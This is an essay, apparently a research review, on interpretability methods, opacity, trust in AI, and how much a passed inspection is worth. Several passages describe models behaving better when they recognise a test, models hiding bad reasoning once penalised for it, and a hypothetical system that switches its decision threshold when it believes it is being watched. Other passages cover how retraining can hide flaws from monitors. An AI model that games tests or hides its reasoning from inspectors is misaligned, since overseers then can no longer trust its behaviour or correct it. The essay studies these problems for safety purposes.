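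The test is strict because it requires a single feature to respond to reasoning of every kind and in every wording. SAE features for simpler concepts can also miss paraphrases, so a persistent search would probably find counterexamples for many of them. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features. Their result doesn't undermine the graph classifier's detection scores, since that classifier doesn't use the features' labels, but it is a reason to distrust a label such as "reasoning" or "checking" until someone has looked for counterexamples.

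### Counting words

A probe could have the same weakness as these features. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for testing methods that analyse written reasoning. They compared several kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the text as a monitor, and with TF-IDF, a baseline that counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that appear in most texts. TF-IDF ignores word order, so it can't represent whether one step follows from another.

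On seven of the tasks, the score was the share of positive cases a method identified multiplied by the share of negative cases. Guessing at random gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always answering "yes" gives 1 × 0 = 0. On data unlike the training data, only word counts and attention probes, which combine information from many tokens, scored clearly above chance on average. Probes and word counts together beat the monitors on six of the nine tasks.

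Two of the tasks concern what produced an answer. In one, a user says which side they favour in a moral dilemma, and the method has to judge from the reasoning whether that preference influenced the model's answer. Linear probes scored 0.81 and the best monitor 0.83 on familiar data. Both fell to about chance when the questions were about sarcasm, while the score of a method based on word counts fell least. Part of the signal was uncertainty, because models that adopted the user's view had wavered more between answers throughout their reasoning. A measure of wavering alone had an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data.

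In the other task, a Stanford professor suggests the correct answer, so a method can't succeed just by spotting mistakes. The monitors scored highest on familiar data, at 0.77. On new questions about everyday physics, attention probes scored highest, at 0.67, while the score for word counts fell from 0.65 to 0.40. Here the activations did seem to add information that the vocabulary lacked.

Activations also helped predict whether a model was about to stop reasoning. All the probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on new data, while the monitors predicted an imminent stop at least 93% of the time, when the true rate was 50%. With so few tasks, the ranking of methods is uncertain. But a new probe should at least outperform word counts on unfamiliar data before anyone treats it as a measure of the model's reasoning.

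### Reasoning that the model never writes down

Models can also solve simple problems in a single pass through the network, without writing any steps. Some tools are meant to put this hidden work into words. A natural-language autoencoder uses two copies of a model, one trained to describe an activation in a short text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text. If the rebuilt activation is accurate, the text must have captured much of what the activation contains.

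Researchers have tried this on about 900 school competition problems in mathematics, which three open models had to answer immediately. The tool described the last activation before the answer, taken about two-thirds of the way through the network. For Gemma 3 27B, the results on the 123 easiest problems were mixed:

| What the description contained | 45 correct answers | 78 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
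| The model's answer, among other numbers or alone | 84% | 47% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% |
| Something like a connected line of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results, and the descriptions for Qwen2.5 7B were of little use. At that depth, the model may not yet have reached an answer, so the tool's failure to find one isn't always an error.

Even a coherent description may be invented, because the tool can recover much of the problem from the activation and could then make up a plausible solution. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem alone, the best of ten let the second copy rebuild the activation as accurately as the real description did. The rebuilding is also imprecise. For versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, using the average activation gave a smaller error than the tool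 did.

The descriptions are least informative about mistakes. Only 6% of the descriptions from before Gemma's wrong answers hinted at an error that could explain the answer. In the most convincing case, Gemma gave a number that isn't prime but is known for passing a common test for primes, and the description mentioned such numbers. When the researchers corrected the description and used it to steer Gemma, the model gave the right answer. But steering with a similar correction from a different problem also produced the right answer 17% of the time, and Claude Opus could guess the mistake without seeing the description.

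## How much transparency is enough?

The tool that puts activations into words rarely found a connected line of reasoning, even behind correct answers to easy problems. An inspector who demanded a full explanation of a network before trusting it would therefore trust none of today's large models. Sufficient transparency, the aim of the three checks, asks for less. The argument for accepting it has three premises:

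1. People trust a network for a particular use, and that trust depends on a few properties.
2. Researchers can test these properties without explaining the rest of the network.
3. A complete explanation may be impossible to obtain, or too large for anyone to understand.

The third premise gives the conclusion less support than it seems to. If nobody can fully explain a network, we may have to accept a partial explanation, but we might instead conclude that nobody should rely on the network. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first two premises, which are more plausible for some uses than for others. A hospital that wants a network to look for collapsed lungs can list what it needs: the probability should reflect the evidence in the scan, stay the same from one scanner to another, and be unaffected by chest drains. Nobody has a convincing list for a language model that works on a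 company's computers for days with little supervision.

### What would a complete account contain?

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In 2009, writing about computer simulations, he called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps and facts that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all. This standard is demanding, since a single unknown element makes a process opaque. Sufficient transparency is less demanding because it in effect removes opacity for one question at a time. A doctor who asks only whether a drain affects the diagnosis needs to know far fewer elements than an engineer who wants to predict every output.

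The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in 2020. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm that the whole program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the input and the hardware.

Programmers usually start from an algorithm and write code to match it, whereas training produces a network's settings without anyone choosing an algorithm. Anyone can record an open model's activations, which already provides much of the run transparency. But functional transparency is missing because the algorithm is unknown. Structural transparency is therefore incomplete too, since nobody can say which settings carry out which of the algorithm's steps.

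Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the worm does and why. By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion settings. Reading one every second, day and night, would take a person about 250 years, and they would still know less about the model than biologists know about the worm.

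*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that it is typically NP-hard, or worse, to find explanations that are both simple and exactly faithful to a network. This means that no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time as the problem grows. But these proofs concern the worst case, and the essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that trained networks are a special class. It compares them with computer programs. No method can verify the behaviour of every possible program, yet engineers have formally verified substantial pieces of real software.

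The same essay accepts that understanding a network down to every neuron is neither likely nor desirable. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, because they affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain. If networks have a similar separation of scales, an inspector might check for deception, which is a large-scale behaviour, without following every small computation. The essay offers this as a plausible story rather than a prediction, and nobody has shown that large models have such a separation.

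A complete account could also be too complicated to use. Oh describes a dilemma in which an explanation of a large network is either entirely true but unusable, or simple enough to use but partly false. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accepts the partly false kind, because scientists routinely understand things through idealised models. Páez also argued that nobody could trace a deep network's successes and failures to particular causal paths inside it. This was too pessimistic, because researchers have since traced such paths in small networks, including paths that close brackets, and parts of them in large models.

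### Trusting what nobody can explain

People often trust devices they don't understand. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives the examples of doctors who rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who check their own pulse after receiving a pacemaker until they gradually come to trust it.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) builds a theory of justified belief, called computational reliabilism, on this idea. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs. Nobody has to show how the algorithm reached the output. Evidence of reliability comes from the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the acceptance of its results by a competent community. People trust microscopes for similar reasons. Microscope makers apply the laws of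 optics, users know what to look for, and other scientists can reject a bad observation.

Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough. He discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to distinguish convicted or wanted criminals from other people by their faces. It reached an AUROC of 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photographs. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result wasn't due to memorisation. Durán argues that, however accurate the network is, nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial traits. Identifying the parts of the network that produced the answer doesn't justify that belief either, because those parts are what is in doubt.

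Inspection could still have helped. If altering the mouth in a photograph, for example by adding a slight smile, had flipped the classification, the makers would have had a specific reason to distrust it. Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation in terms of recognisable features could give grounds for or against an output.

Reliabilism also needs to specify the cases in which an algorithm has to be reliable. The drain network ranked patients almost perfectly when the presence of a drain matched the presence of disease, and worse than chance when it didn't. Whether the network is reliable therefore depends on which patients one counts, which philosophers call the generality problem. The three checks can help, because finding that a network relies on drains shows for which patients it will stop performing well. Inspection is then another source of evidence about reliability, and it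 needs validation like any other.

Shen deals with the generality problem by writing down what the model must do, in what Shen calls a trust contract. It specifies the data on which the model will work, the tasks it must perform, and what counts as success. The question is then how probable success is, given all the evidence:

$$P\bigl(S(f)=1 \mid \mathcal{B}\bigr).$$

Here *f* is the model, *S*(*f*) is 1 if the model fulfils the contract and 0 if it doesn't, and 𝓑 is the evidence collected about its behaviour. A contract for the X-ray network might require it to miss no more than 2% of collapsed lungs in adults who arrive at one hospital without a chest drain.

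According to Shen, interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of trust, whereas the ability to run the model at will on any input is both. Interpretability isn't necessary because enough tests on the right data can show whether that trust is warranted. It isn't sufficient because knowing how a model works doesn't always reveal what it will do, and the explanation might be wrong. Shen grants that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed and can help when nobody has managed to write a precise contract.

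The main difficulty is getting the right data, because a model may respond to signs that distinguish a test from real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations for two prompts, one that suggested a test and one that didn't, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. In principle, perfectly realistic tests would have revealed the same misbehaviour, but such tests are hard to build.

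### Why researchers stopped aiming for everything

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this case to argue that partial understanding can be enough for useful safety work. Anthropic's researchers knew very little about how the model recognised tests, and the simple subtraction worked at least as well as SAEs, which the field had worked on for years.

Their own team had once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. They give several reasons for abandoning that goal:

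- networks store overlapping concepts, sometimes spread over several layers
- SAEs leave errors in the activations they rebuild, and these errors show no sign of disappearing
- networks compensate when researchers remove a part, which muddies the results of interventions
- modern systems write long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold many-turn conversations, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining

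For much of 2024, the team tried to reduce the errors in SAEs, but nobody knew how small an error had to be for an SAE to be good enough for any particular purpose. The team now judges a method by its results on a concrete task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. In a talk on this change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reported that such tasks supported the view described earlier that SAEs help more with finding unexpected concepts than with acting on known ones.

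Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The idea is that a deceptive model can write whatever its examiners want to read, but faking its internal computation should be much harder. According to the Longterm Wiki, Anthropic aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even this target falls short of complete transparency, since it covers only problems and not all of them.

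By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed partly because recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

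*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used such an autoencoder when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't write this down, and they confirmed their findings with other methods.

These changes of direction are stronger evidence that complete transparency is far off than that partial transparency is enough. Both teams chose the work they thought would be most useful soon, but that work could still be inadequate. Some critics think the choice itself was a mistake. A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs from their expected uses, since Newton, for example, would have had to predict the uses of mechanics before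 inventing it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that pursuing measurable results crowds out the pursuit of understanding.

### What is a passed check worth?

Finding one fault in a model is easier than showing that it has none. The calculation for hidden cues works for any check, and it can include false alarms and a second check. Suppose again that 30% of models have a serious flaw, and that a check catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

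| | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 |
| Passed | 60 | 630 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

Of the 690 models that pass, 60 are flawed, so a pass lowers the risk of a flaw from 30% to about 9%. In Shen's terms, if the contract only requires the model to be free of such flaws, the probability of success after a pass is about 91%.

A second check with the same error rates would catch 48 of the remaining 60 flawed models if its errors were independent of the first check's. In practice it may catch fewer, because a flaw that is hard for one check to find is often hard for another. In the table, the second check always flags 63 of the 630 remaining sound models.

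| Flawed models caught, out of the 60 that passed the first check | Flawed models left | Risk after passing both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (independent errors) | 12 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 30 | 5.0% |
| 15 | 45 | 7.4% |
| 0 | 60 | 9.6% |

In the last row, the second check makes the results slightly worse. It rejects only sound models, which raises the share of flawed models among those that pass. Even in the best case, the two checks together reject 133 of the 700 sound models.

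Two checks are likely to fail together when they share a source of failure. Two probes that read the same layer will both miss information that the layer stores in a form they can't recover. A test of activations and a test of behaviour probably share fewer sources of failure, although both could become unreliable if the model recognises that it is being tested.

Repeating the same check has a similar limit. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda hoped for tools that would pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Taken literally, such a tool has an 81% chance of detecting a randomly chosen concept in any one check. Repeating the check raises the chance towards 90% but no further, because the tool never detects one concept in ten.

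These results depend on accurate error rates. If the check catches 80% of flaws that researchers have planted but only 40% of natural ones, 180 flawed models pass along with the 630 sound ones, and the risk after a pass is 22%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns of another error: probes, SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose settings are random. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions because they had not corrected for running so many statistical tests. Before passing the X-ray network because it has a "lung" feature, an inspector should therefore confirm that the same search doesn't find one in an untrained network.

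### The case for demanding a guarantee

A serious objection to partial checks is that most of an inspection method's safety value comes from a guarantee that it missed nothing. Without that guarantee, developers can't safely use the method to improve their models, because pushing a model to pass the check also pushes it towards flaws the check can't detect.

Suppose the developers of the 1,000 models retrain every flagged one until the warning disappears. Retraining can clear the warning by removing the flaw or by moving it somewhere the check doesn't cover, and the developers see the same result either way. All 1,000 models now pass, including the 60 flawed ones that passed originally.

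| Share of the 240 detected flaws that retraining only hides | Flawed models among the 1,000 | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6% |
| Half | 180 | 18% |
| 90% | 276 | 28% |
| All | 300 | 30% |

If retraining mostly hides flaws, developers learn almost nothing from a pass. There is some evidence that this happens. Henry cites an OpenAI finding that penalising a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning teaches it to hide them. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model noting that it should lie. That detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss any model that deceives without saying so.

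Choosing among models can fail too, even if nobody trains against the check. Suppose a developer tries one new design after another until one passes. If 30% of designs are flawed, the chosen one still has about a 9% chance of being flawed. But if 99% are flawed, then out of 1,000 designs, 198 of the 990 flawed ones and 9 of the 10 sound ones would pass, so the chance would be 96%. People who expect most designs for very powerful AI to be unsafe therefore have good reason to find a passed check unconvincing. People disagree about partial inspection partly because they disagree about how common flaws are.

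Explaining a larger share of the network doesn't solve the problem either, because a dangerous mechanism could be very small. The bracket-closing networks' handling of distant pairs depended almost entirely on one link, so an inspector could have explained 99% of a network and still missed that link. Existing guarantees are narrow, such as certified bounds on how much SAE features change when the input is reworded.

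### How much can the replies recover?

Developers can keep some checks out of training, for example by using one check freely while they build a model and reserving another for the final decision. Suppose retraining has hidden half of the detected flaws from the first check, leaving 180 flawed models among the 1,000. If the reserved check has the usual error rates and retraining hasn't affected it, 36 flawed and 738 sound models pass, and the risk that a passing model is flawed falls from 18% to 4.7%. But the reserved check loses its value if developers respond to each failure by adjusting the model and trying again. They should first investigate what caused the flaw, as Lindsey's team now emphasises.

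Combining different checks also helps, especially if one of them doesn't depend on a list of suspected features. In an episode of the podcast AXRP (2023), a guest described mechanistic anomaly detection, which would raise an alarm when a model in use works in a way that it didn't during testing, even if its output looks normal. An X-ray network that usually relied on the lung could trigger the alarm the first time it relied on a tag, even if nobody had thought of tags or explained the network. However, the method would miss a network that had relied on a tag throughout testing, and it could raise false alarms for patients who were unusual in harmless ways.

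For very rare failures, even many ordinary tests may be too few. If a model gets through a million randomly chosen cases without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 catastrophes in a billion uses. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do better than random testing by analysing the network itself. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes progress only towards matching random testing, in networks with random settings and in trained networks of two layers. If the approach ever worked on large models, it could bound a risk without producing a readable explanation.

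A developer can also limit the claim to one use. The X-ray network only outputs a probability. If a radiologist also reads each scan, a 9% chance of an undetected flaw may be acceptable, since mistakes would affect one patient at a time and the hospital could switch the network off. The same 9% would be far too high for a system that controls a power grid. This is why Páez argues that accuracy and a good explanation can't produce trust by themselves. Trust involves deciding to act on an output, which depends on the stakes and how much risk people will accept.

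A limited claim can also become outdated, because a check that was sufficient for one model may not be sufficient for its successor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the *degree* to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended, and warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Together, these replies show that partial checks have some value. But partial checks can't guarantee that a model has no dangerous behaviour, so the objection still holds where a single missed flaw could cause irreversible harm. It also applies to every other available method, since no amount of outside testing can prove that a large model is free of such behaviour.

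### Sound beliefs and bad aims

The three checks test only how a model forms its judgments. Even if they worked perfectly, a model could pass them and still use good judgments for bad purposes.

Consider a hospital system that estimates the probability *p* of a collapsed lung and then decides whether to recommend a drain. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who needs a drain, and *C* the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when

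$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the system should recommend a drain whenever *p* is above 10%. Suppose training instead produced a system that keeps the number of drains low and recommends one only when *p* is above 90%. It would send home a patient with a 60% chance of a collapsed lung.

This system can pass all three checks. Its probabilities follow the evidence exactly, it represents patients with the same condition similarly, and its decisions depend on the lung and not on the scanner or an existing drain. Its beliefs could be identical to those of a system that serves the patients well.

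Ordinary tests of its decisions would soon reveal the fault. A more dangerous version would also estimate the probability that it was being tested, and use the 10% threshold whenever that probability was above one half. Its belief about being tested could follow the evidence just as well as its belief about the lung. The relevance check would catch this version only if the inspector thought to treat signs of a test as an irrelevant feature and vary them. After the experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an inspector probably would think to do this, but the system's aims could also depend on some condition that nobody has considered.

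Internal signals could also help test the system's aims. An inspector who had found the direction that represents the system's belief that the lung has collapsed could raise that belief gradually from 0% to 100% and note where the recommendation changes. A change at 90% would mean that the system in effect treats an unnecessary drain as nine times as bad as an untreated collapsed lung. To expose the more dangerous version, the inspector would have to repeat the experiment while also lowering the system's belief that it is being tested.
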